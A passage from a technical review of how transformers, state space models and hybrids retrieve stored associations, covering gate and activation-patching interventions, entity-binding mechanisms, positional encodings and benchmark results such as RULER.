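Expanding S gives "a b d e f g h". The parent of a and b is d, the parent of f is g, and the parent of d, e and g is h. The prompt "a b d e f g h | a" should therefore continue with d, two places to the right of the a. With d as the query, the same string should continue with h, four places to the right of the d, so no fixed distance works for every query. If a symbol occurs more than once, the query refers to its last occurrence, which is a hard case according to the theory of length generalisation.

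The architectures mostly kept their mechanisms. Attention, Based and BaseConv showed recovery at the value (here the parent), while Mamba, H3 and Hyena showed it at the key or the query. Mamba did surprisingly well in the first version's experiment with a vocabulary of 20 and rules of up to ten symbols, getting 92.2% right against 80.9% for attention.

When Arora and colleagues removed Mamba's short convolutions, the model could learn the task by the same kind of induction as attention, storing the association at the value before retrieval. The state space part can therefore take over the linking step on this task. One possible reason is that the task trains it to link distant symbols even with the convolutions in place, since a convolution of width four cannot reach a parent four places away.

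Treecall is a less pure test of retrieval than the random pairs because all the strings in an experiment come from the same grammar, so a model can learn which parents are likely without reading the string. One-layer attention, which failed at ordinary recall, still got 74.7% on an easier version of Treecall, compared with 96.3% for two layers. To check for memorisation, Arora and colleagues held back a fifth of the possible query–answer pairs from training. The largest attention model got 95.6% on pairs seen in training and 68.1% on the held-back pairs.

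### Recall that a model could learn but doesn't

Fixed-state models can also fail for reasons unrelated to the size of their memory. Boesch and Wee placed four pairs at the start of a string, followed by distractors and a query. Recurrent models that had handled 32 pairs without distractors scored about 2%, the same as guessing, even at 64 tokens, the shortest length. Their accuracy was no worse at 256 tokens, which is hard to explain by gradual forgetting.

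Boesch and Wee fixed this by randomly varying the distance between the pairs and the query during training, which brought seven of ten runs above 80%. Without this variation, only one of ten runs exceeded 80%, even though each string trained the model on four answers instead of one. At 512 tokens, all six runs failed when the distance increased on a fixed schedule, but all six succeeded when it increased only while the model's accuracy held up.

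*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports a similar gap at language-model scale. When linear-attention models were trained directly on recall, the number of pairs they could retrieve grew roughly in proportion to their state size, much as Koren and colleagues' theory predicts. Standard language-model training did not reliably produce the same ability. A poor recall score from a pretrained model is therefore weak evidence about how much its state can hold.

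*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) used interventions to find out what goes wrong with retrieval in two pretrained Mamba-2 models with seven to eight billion parameters. The models were given a name first and then a phone book, so in principle they needed to store only one number. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

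The difference came from the gates, which control how strongly each token overwrites the state. Yarden and colleagues ran the phone book with and without the marker and swapped the gate values at the ten digits of the right number. With the gate values from the marked version, the model did almost as well on the unmarked version as on the marked one. The reverse swap removed the marker's benefit. Strengthening the gates at those ten digits brought accuracy close to 100%, and weakening them brought it close to zero.

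So the state could hold the number, but the gates usually failed to write it strongly enough. Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of each layer to find how many layers the model needed to distinguish the right entry from the others. With the marker, it needed one or two. Without it, the signal took nearly ten layers to reach full strength in the token vectors and appeared in the gates several layers after that. By then, many of the layers that matter most for storing the number had already run.

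### What the mechanism adds to accuracy

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should compare architectures by mechanism as well as accuracy. The best support for this comes from the one-layer experiments, in which attention collapsed and Mamba did not. In the two-layer models, the positions at which the answer recovered had suggested this difference, but accuracy had not.

Knowing a model's mechanism was less useful for predicting how well it would generalise. Attention did best on the held-back Treecall pairs. However, H3, which uses direct retrieval, beat Mamba at three of the five sizes tested, and BaseConv hardly generalised even though it used induction on familiar pairs. Arora and colleagues conclude that induction was no more general than direct retrieval. An evaluator who inferred from recovery at the value position that a model had learnt the right rule would have been wrong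 about BaseConv.

The attribution score also needs to be read alongside accuracy. Because the score is a ratio, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 2% can score as highly as one that gives it 98%. Arora and colleagues excluded models in which corrupting the key lowered the right answer's probability by less than one percentage point, but this still leaves in some very weak models.

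A much smaller experiment shows the mechanism behind an error that an average score had hidden. A researcher posting on an online forum trained two tiny attention-only transformers on strings that repeated a sequence of six random letters four times. One was an ordinary two-layer model, and the other had a single layer that blended each token's key vector with the previous token's. The researcher studied their weights and attention patterns without intervening on them, and found that the direct path from the input to the output strongly lowered the probability of repeating the current letter. This usually helps in random strings, because the next letter matches the current one only one time in 26.

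It also suggested that the models would do worse on blocks of doubled letters, such as AABBCC. On these blocks, the average prediction error rose from 1.24 to 2.31 in the one-layer model and from 1.40 to 2.31 in the two-layer model. The blocks belong to the training distribution, but with letters drawn at random, only about one block in 17,600 has this form. Each model would therefore have seen roughly 150 of them among its 2.56 million training strings, too few to have much effect on the average error across all blocks.

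The same analysis predicted how the models would differ on strings with two different blocks, such as "XYZRSTABCDEF", which neither model had seen before. The two-layer model seemed to look for the earliest suitable letter and the one-layer model for a recent one. As predicted, the two-layer model's error was much lower when the string continued with the first block (0.73) than with the second (6.42). The one-layer model's error was slightly higher for the first block (0.99) than for the second (0.73).

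Accuracy tests could have found both results. Someone who sorted a large enough test set by error would have noticed the doubled letters, and someone who thought of mixing blocks would have seen the models diverge. Studying the mechanism suggested which strings to try, and ordinary tests then confirmed the predictions.

### What an intervention can miss

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that restoring an activation shows whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while breaking it shows whether it is necessary. If a model needs information from two positions at once, restoring only one does not bring the answer back, so Arora and colleagues' procedure would miss both. Breaking either one in the original run would ruin the answer. If either position is enough by itself, restoring identifies both, but breaking one at a time misses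 them. Yarden and colleagues' gate experiment is unusually convincing because the swap worked in both directions.

Disabling a component can make it seem less important than it is, commonly because a backup component compensates. In some language models, when an experimenter disables an important attention head, another head that normally contributes little takes over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backup restores about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled head appears only about 30% as important as it was.

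The choice of corruption also limits what an experiment can find. Replacing the key reveals the parts of a model that respond to the key's identity. If a model always returned the value of the second pair, changing C to K would not change its output, and Arora and colleagues' filter would exclude the model instead of identifying its shortcut. Swapping two whole pairs would reveal the shortcut, because the right answer would stay the same but its position would change.

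Measuring the result as a probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If the corruption has already pushed that answer's probability close to zero, a component that lowers it further barely changes the measurement. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives an example from a name-prediction task, where measuring probability failed to reveal one of two attention heads known to work against the right answer.

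The intervention itself may also create the mechanism it appears to reveal. Replacing one activation with its value from another prompt puts the model in a state that may never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many methods push activations outside their normal range, and that this can activate pathways the model does not otherwise use, even when the model gives the expected answer.

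To measure the problem, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models and kept them inactive on every ordinary test prompt. Liu and Chen then tested a method that searches for the best direction in which to change the activation, using a task of choosing between "he" and "she". For the kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect, 81% to 100% of the method's successes came mainly through the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found signs of such errors in at most 0.8% of successful interventions, although their detector works poorly when every neuron stays within its usual range. In an unmodified Qwen model, a restricted form of the search produced suspicious successes about 30% of the time on a grammar task. Arora and colleagues copied whole saved activations instead of searching for a direction, which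 probably makes their results less vulnerable.

Their models were also small, with two layers in the main experiments, and were trained only on the task. A pretrained model has many more layers and heads, which could split the computation or compensate for one another. Koren and colleagues found that pretrained Mamba-2 models with up to 2.7 billion parameters recall less as the number of pairs grows, as their theory predicts, but a model could behave this way without using the same circuit.

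## How pretrained language models mix ways of retrieving

Interventions on pretrained transformers show that one model can use several retrieval methods to answer the same question. Most of this evidence comes from entity binding tasks, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" The first studies mostly used short lists and concluded that models find the answer by its place in the list.

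### Finding an answer by its place

Feng and Steinhardt gave LLaMA-30b two names, each paired with a country. In their account, the model adds the same tag, a binding ID, to both members of a pair, then answers by finding the country whose tag matches the queried name's. They estimated the difference between the first pair's tag and the second's by averaging activations over 500 samples. When they used this difference to swap the two countries' tags, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the names' tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

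The tags follow the order of the pairs, yet moving the activations to different token positions hardly changed the answers. In this line of work, "position" therefore means a pair's place in the list, such as first or second, not its distance in tokens. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a small set of directions in the activations that mainly encode order and determine which items the model binds together. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) gives this way of retrieving a clearer name, the order-ID mechanism.

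Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the computation through the attention heads of Llama-7B. They gave the model prompts describing objects in seven boxes and asked what one box contained. A circuit of 72 heads matched the whole model's accuracy of 66%, compared with 14% for guessing. Some heads located the right object, others passed its position to the end of the prompt, and a last group used that position to fetch the object.

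In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The right answer was coffee in the first story and tea in the second, which had different drinks and introduced the characters in the opposite order. Copying the final token's vector from the second story into the first, at any layer from 34 to 52, made the model answer "beer", which was the right answer to neither question. Beer had the same position in the first story as tea had in the second, so the copied vector must have referred to a position in the story. Copying the vector at layers after 56 made the model answer "tea", because by then it had already retrieved the drink.

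With only two pairs, however, every pair is either first or last, so these experiments could not show how well the mechanism works in the middle of a list.

### Three mechanisms that usually agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 groups of items and proposed that models combine three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism uses the query to work out which group is relevant, then fetches the answer from the group at that place in the list.
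- The lexical mechanism carries the queried word forward and fetches the item that goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to the answer itself and fetches the token it points to.

The lexical mechanism is the most similar to an induction circuit. The reflexive mechanism is less intuitive, but it lets the model retrieve an answer that comes before the queried word. In "Ann loves pie", the vector at "pie" can contain a pointer back to "Ann". When the question repeats "pie", the model can pick up the pointer from the earlier "pie" and follow it to "Ann".

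On an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as these:

| | Statements | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Counterfactual | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

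They ran the model on both prompts and replaced the final token's vector in the original run with the one from the counterfactual run. They did this at the last layer before the model fetches its answer, when the vector should say where to look but not yet what is there. The new answer depends on what the vector contains:

| Content of the copied vector | Where it leads in the original prompt | Answer |
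|---|---|---|
| The second group (positional) | Joe loves jam | jam |
| The word "Ann" (lexical) | Ann loves ale | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | Pete loves pie | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | Tim loves tea | tea |

The reflexive result has another possible explanation. "Pie" is also the counterfactual prompt's own answer, so the intervention might have copied that answer rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" in the counterfactual with "cod", a word absent from the original prompt. If the vector held the answer, the model should have answered "cod", but it did not. It did answer "cod" when they intervened one layer later, which shows that the model can give an answer absent from the original prompt. This is convincing evidence that the earlier vector held a pointer.

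They also tested the pointer's route by blocking attention. For questions whose answer came first in its group, accuracy fell to 6% when they stopped the queried word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token just after it. For questions that could use the lexical mechanism, accuracy was still 90% when they stopped the queried word from attending to any item in the list, because the word already contains the information this mechanism needs.

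### Why the middle of a list is different

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two binding tasks and two of them on all ten tasks. With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost by itself when the copied vector pointed to the first or last group. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the rest matched none of the three mechanisms but came from groups near the one the positional mechanism indicated, so the model's positional information was less precise there than at the ends.

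The other two mechanisms were more precise. In the middle of the list, the model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group and on the reflexive mechanism when it came first. It used both when the answer stood between two other items.

The blur grew as Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the list from 3 groups to 20. Longer lists also contain more text, so they padded the shorter ones with filler to the same length, and the results still depended mainly on the number of groups. Simple classifiers trained on the activations could distinguish the first and last groups from the others but confused those in the middle, more so as lists grew longer. The earlier positional account therefore described short lists well but not long ones.

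To check whether the three mechanisms were enough to explain the model's behaviour, Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined them in a formula. If the copied vector points to group $i_P$ by position, $i_L$ by the queried word and $i_R$ by the pointer, the score of the candidate answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

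The first term is a bell curve centred on group $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three places. They fitted the weights on 70% of the combinations and tested the formula on other combinations.

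The table gives results for the smallest Gemma model on a task about musicians, their genres and their instruments. The measure is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two probability distributions, so it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
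| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| All three, with no blur in position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula's probabilities agree with the model's at about 95% on average. A formula that uses only the exact position gets 44%, which is worse than giving every group the same probability, because it puts all its probability on one answer while the model usually spreads its probability out. The result supports both the mixture and the blur. The 95% measures agreement between distributions over the listed candidates after an intervention, not the share of the model's answers that the formula predicts on ordinary questions.

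### Longer text and different prompts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences between the groups. The mixture changed little at first, even when the text became ten times as long. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker and the model relied slightly more on position, although the positional information was more blurred. That information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could help explain the "lost in the middle" effect, language models' poorer use of information in the middle of a long prompt. This is plausible, but they tested sentences with simple templates, not the long documents where people usually observe the effect.

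The mixture may also depend on how a question is asked. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes a similar positional blur in a task where the prompt describes objects being removed from boxes. The effect was much weaker, if present at all, when the prompt began with two worked examples. Measurements of a model's mixture may therefore differ depending on whether the prompt includes examples.

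Results from these open models may not extend to the strongest ones either. *Slot Machines* (2026) studied how models represent the current entity and the previous one at the same time, and found a binding task that its smaller models struggled with but newer frontier models could do. The frontier models may have developed a better binding mechanism, or they may work around the limits of the smaller models' mechanism.

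### Position and content in 22 models

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' nine models all apply rotary encodings (RoPE) in every layer. Many newer models treat position differently in different layers. Some use no positional encoding (NoPE) in certain layers, and others change how fast the rotations turn with distance. These designs often also use sliding-window layers, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. They alternate these with full-attention layers so that the model can still use the whole context.

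Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, asked whether such hybrids retrieve differently. They repeated the intervention on 22 models from eight families, with 20 groups in each list. They used 1,000 samples for each of 29 combinations of task and question type, and counted how many answers followed the positional ($P$), lexical ($L$) and reflexive ($R$) mechanisms. Because the lexical and reflexive mechanisms both depend on the items themselves, Enouen and Galhotra group them as semantic retrieval. Their positional ratio is

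$$r_{\text{pos}} = \frac{P}{L + R}.$$

All 13 models with RoPE throughout had a ratio of 0.59 or more, and all nine hybrids had a ratio of 0.53 or less. The table shows six of them, with each column before the last giving a percentage of all answers:

| Model | Type | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | None of these | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | RoPE | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 29.2 | 1.85 |
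| Gemma 2 27B | RoPE | 33.0 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 33.3 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RoPE | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 35.4 | 0.59 |
| Command R7B | Hybrid | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 36.9 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Hybrid | 20.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 | 16.9 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 2B | Hybrid | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 21.8 | 0.28 |

Position accounted for more answers than either of the two semantic mechanisms in every RoPE model, but in none of the hybrids. In nine of the 13 RoPE models, however, the two semantic mechanisms together accounted for more answers than position did.

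The split also holds for the pooled results but not for every task, and the ratio leaves out answers that match no mechanism. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' RoPE models, those answers clustered around the positional mechanism's target, so many of them may be imprecise positional retrieval. If all the unclassified answers that differed from the original one counted as positional, the hybrid SmolLM3 would have a ratio of 1.56 and Llama 3.1 8B only 1.27. That probably counts too many answers as positional, especially for hybrids, where nobody has shown the same clustering. The change between generations of Gemma is harder to dismiss. The ratio ranged from 0.65 to 0.98 in Gemma 2, from 0.34 to 0.48 in Gemma 3 and from 0.28 to 0.38 in Gemma 4.

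### A comparison with the training held constant

The 22 models differ in much more than their positional encodings, so Enouen and Galhotra turned to three 665-million-parameter models from *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). All three were trained with the same settings on 100 billion tokens, in sequences of about 16,000 tokens. One uses full attention and RoPE in every layer. The other two alternate full-attention layers with layers that have an attention window of 128 tokens. One of these two uses RoPE in every layer, and the other uses RoPE in the windowed layers and NoPE in the full-attention layers.

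Enouen and Galhotra tested pretrained language models on statements that placed 20 objects in 20 boxes. They also trained simple classifiers on the vector at each box's letter, halfway through the network, one to predict the box's place in the list and another to predict the object in the box.

| Model | Positional ratio | Place in the list | Object in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, RoPE | 0.30 | 94.8% | 99.0% |
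| Windowed, RoPE | 0.40 | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Windowed, NoPE in full-attention layers | 0.14 | 82.7% | 99.4% |

The window alone did not make retrieval more semantic, but removing RoPE from the full-attention layers cut the ratio by more than half. The NoPE model also represented a box's place less clearly, but its contents just as well. The pattern held after further training on sequences of about 32,000 tokens, with ratios of 0.26, 0.27 and 0.13. This is good evidence that the positional encoding caused the shift, although it comes from one small model of each design and one task. The values 0.59 and 0.53 are also not general thresholds, since even the full-attention RoPE model falls well below both on this task.

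Enouen and Galhotra attribute the shift towards content to how the NoPE model's layers get information about position. The layers with explicit positions attend only within a window, and the layers that attend to the whole text have no explicit positions. Places in a long list should therefore be hard to learn, so the model comes to rely on content. If the explanation is right, smaller windows should strengthen the shift, but they have not tested this. The list of 20 boxes probably takes only about 140 tokens, so a single window covers most of it and hardly limits the model on the test prompt. If the explanation is right, the effect must therefore come mainly from what the model learnt on longer texts. The classifiers cannot settle this, since they show what information is present but not how the model uses it.

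Three models that combine attention with recurrent layers had ratios of 0.59, 0.60 and 0.72, above those of all nine hybrids. One of them, Granite 4.0-H 1B, has a high ratio even though its attention layers have no positional encoding. This may be because its other layers, which are Mamba-2, carry information about order across the whole text and not just within a window. However, nearly half of Granite's answers matched none of the three mechanisms, so its ratio is weak evidence of how it retrieves.

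### What an average score hides

The choice of encoding also affects performance. Qiao and colleagues ran their hybrids with different layers limited to about 2,048 tokens of context. Error on long texts rose sharply when they limited the full-attention layers but changed little when they limited the others. They concluded that full attention does most of the long-range retrieval, and they recommended NoPE in those layers because it clearly improved results on long contexts. On this reading, the NoPE model is better at retrieval.

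Enouen and Galhotra tested that reading with a benchmark from Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*. RULER has 13 tasks, and its headline score is their plain average. Eight are needle-in-a-haystack tasks, which hide one or more sentences, such as one giving the "magic number" for a certain word, in a long text and then ask for the number. The others cover question answering, tracking variables and finding frequent words. At 16,000 tokens, the three models scored as follows:

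| Tasks | Full attention, RoPE | Windowed, RoPE | Windowed, NoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 tasks | 47.1 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| Return every value of one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Return the values of several keys | 35.0 | 38.4 | 85.7 |
| Answer questions (2 tasks) | 38.7 | 36.7 | 43.4 |
| Track variables or find frequent words (3 tasks) | 16.9 | 18.5 | 17.5 |
| Return one value among competing keys | 91.2 | 84.8 | 78.0 |

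The NoPE model's average is 11.2 points higher than the full-attention RoPE model's, or about 146 points in total over the 13 tasks. The two tasks with several values to return account for 96.5 of those points. The 13.2-point loss in the last row lowers the average by only one point, so someone who read only the average would see a clear improvement and miss the loss.

The two tasks with the largest gains are also weak tests of matching. In Hsieh and colleagues' examples of both, the question asks for all the magic numbers in the text, and the scoring checks only that the right numbers appear. A model could get full marks by returning every number it found, without checking which key each belonged to.

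Enouen and Galhotra built a test that requires this check. They hid four keys, each paired with a number, in a collection of essays and asked for one of the numbers. Each key consists of four words in random order, and the researchers varied how many words all four keys share. With two shared words, the keys might include "river-lamp-coat-drum" and "salt-drum-fence-river". Guessing among the four numbers would be right 25% of the time.

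| Words shared by all keys | Full attention, RoPE | Windowed, RoPE | Windowed, NoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 97.0% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| 1 of 4 | 90.8% | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 84.6% | 75.4% | 57.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 70.8% | 60.2% | 52.6% |

The NoPE model now comes last at every level. It trails the full-attention RoPE model by 8.8 points with no shared words and by 27.2 points with two. Enouen and Galhotra attribute this to semantic retrieval, which finds relevant content well but has trouble choosing between similar keys.

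It is less clear what causes this trade-off, because the windowed RoPE model also lost accuracy even though its retrieval had not become more semantic. After the further training on longer sequences, with two shared words, adding the window lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 57.4%, and then removing RoPE from the full-attention layers lowered it by only another 10.6 points, to 46.8%. However, the two models made different errors at that stage. At least 82% of the NoPE model's wrong answers were numbers that belonged to a competing key, while about half of the windowed RoPE model's wrong answers contained none of the four numbers and were mostly meaningless repetition.

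The explanation also has a gap, because similar keys should make positional retrieval harder too. To use the positional mechanism, a model must first find the queried key's position in the list, and it can only do that by comparing the key's content with the other keys. The NoPE model also gained on another of RULER's tasks with competing keys, so competition alone does not predict a loss. An intervention during the confusable-key test would show more directly which mechanism produces the errors.

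RULER also doesn't show where in the text a model fails, because it gives one score for each text length and does not control where the needle is. Hsieh and colleagues list this as a limitation of their benchmark. They inspected the errors of Yi-34B, an open model, on texts that consisted entirely of needles. The model often returned a value located near the right one in the text, much as we would expect if it tracked position imprecisely.

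### Positional and symbolic heads

Urrutia and colleagues studied the same contrast in individual attention heads. They call a head positional if it keeps attending to the same positions when the tokens move, and symbolic if its attention follows the tokens. They trained a 12-layer rotary model with one head per layer on each of their two tasks, with up to four jumps in a row. The number task requires jumping back a given number of steps, and the letter task requires finding the pair that a letter identifies. The number task needed both kinds of head, while the letter task needed only symbolic ones. On both tasks, accuracy reached its maximum once the heads had become clearly positional or symbolic.

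They also explained why the number task is harder on long inputs. For each task they constructed a one-layer solution and calculated its discrepancy, the largest possible gap between the highest attention score and the second highest. As this gap approaches zero, the head can no longer single out the right token. For an input of length $n$, the discrepancy is at most

$$\min\left\{1-\cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\} \text{ for the number task,} \qquad 1-\cos(\omega - n\theta) \text{ for the letter task,}$$

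where $\theta$ is the angle by which RoPE turns a vector at each step and $\omega$ is $2\pi$ divided by the number of letters. With the angles they took from their trained models and eight letters, the limits are about 0.20 and 0.27 for 10 tokens. For 100 tokens they are 0.002 and 0.13. Setting $\theta$ to zero, which is the same as using NoPE, keeps the letter task's limit constant at any length.

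The trained models behaved as the limits suggest. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to length 850 (53 times the original length), while the number model hardly worked beyond its training lengths. With their reasoning modes off, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed the same difference on one-jump versions of the tasks. At length 100, all three were right less than 10% of the time on the number task and more than 65% of the time on the letter task.

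These results help explain why NoPE could help content matching over long distances. They are weaker evidence about the positional mechanism in entity binding, because the number task requires counting back exactly from the end, while a list of people and drinks only requires the model to recognise the second or the fifteenth group. A model can also answer a binding question by content when its positional mechanism fails, which it cannot do in the number task.

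### Whether a mixture can be the right rule

A model that mixes three mechanisms can still follow the right rule, because the rule concerns only which answers the model gives. The positional mechanism is not in itself a shortcut. It uses the query to find the matching position, unlike the middle-token rule in trigger-output copying, which ignores where the first trigger is. If the positional mechanism always found the exact position, it would always give the right answer.

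The mechanisms normally indicate the same answer. They disagree between jam, ale and pie only because the experimenters copied a vector from another prompt. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues arranged their interventions so that position agreed with one of the other two mechanisms, the model consistently chose the answer that both indicated. Their formula also implies that if all three terms favour one group and have positive weights, that group gets the highest score however wide the bell curve is. Imprecise positional information therefore lowers the model's confidence but does not by itself make its answer wrong.

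But the formula assumes that the queried word matches exactly one group. If a task allows similar keys, content matching may partly support the wrong key, and the rule is right only if the model can still tell the keys apart. By this standard, none of the three 665-million-parameter models has the right rule for the confusable-key task, although the full-attention RoPE model comes closest. If the same key can occur twice and the task asks for its latest value, the model also needs information about order, as in the flip-flop task.

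The mixture also affects what an evaluator can learn from an error. Imprecise positional retrieval should lead to answers from neighbouring groups, while imprecise content matching should lead to answers from similar keys, wherever they are. Enouen and Galhotra's test cannot distinguish these errors, because every competing key shares the same number of words with the queried one. A test could separate them by placing a very similar key far from the target and a dissimilar one next to it.
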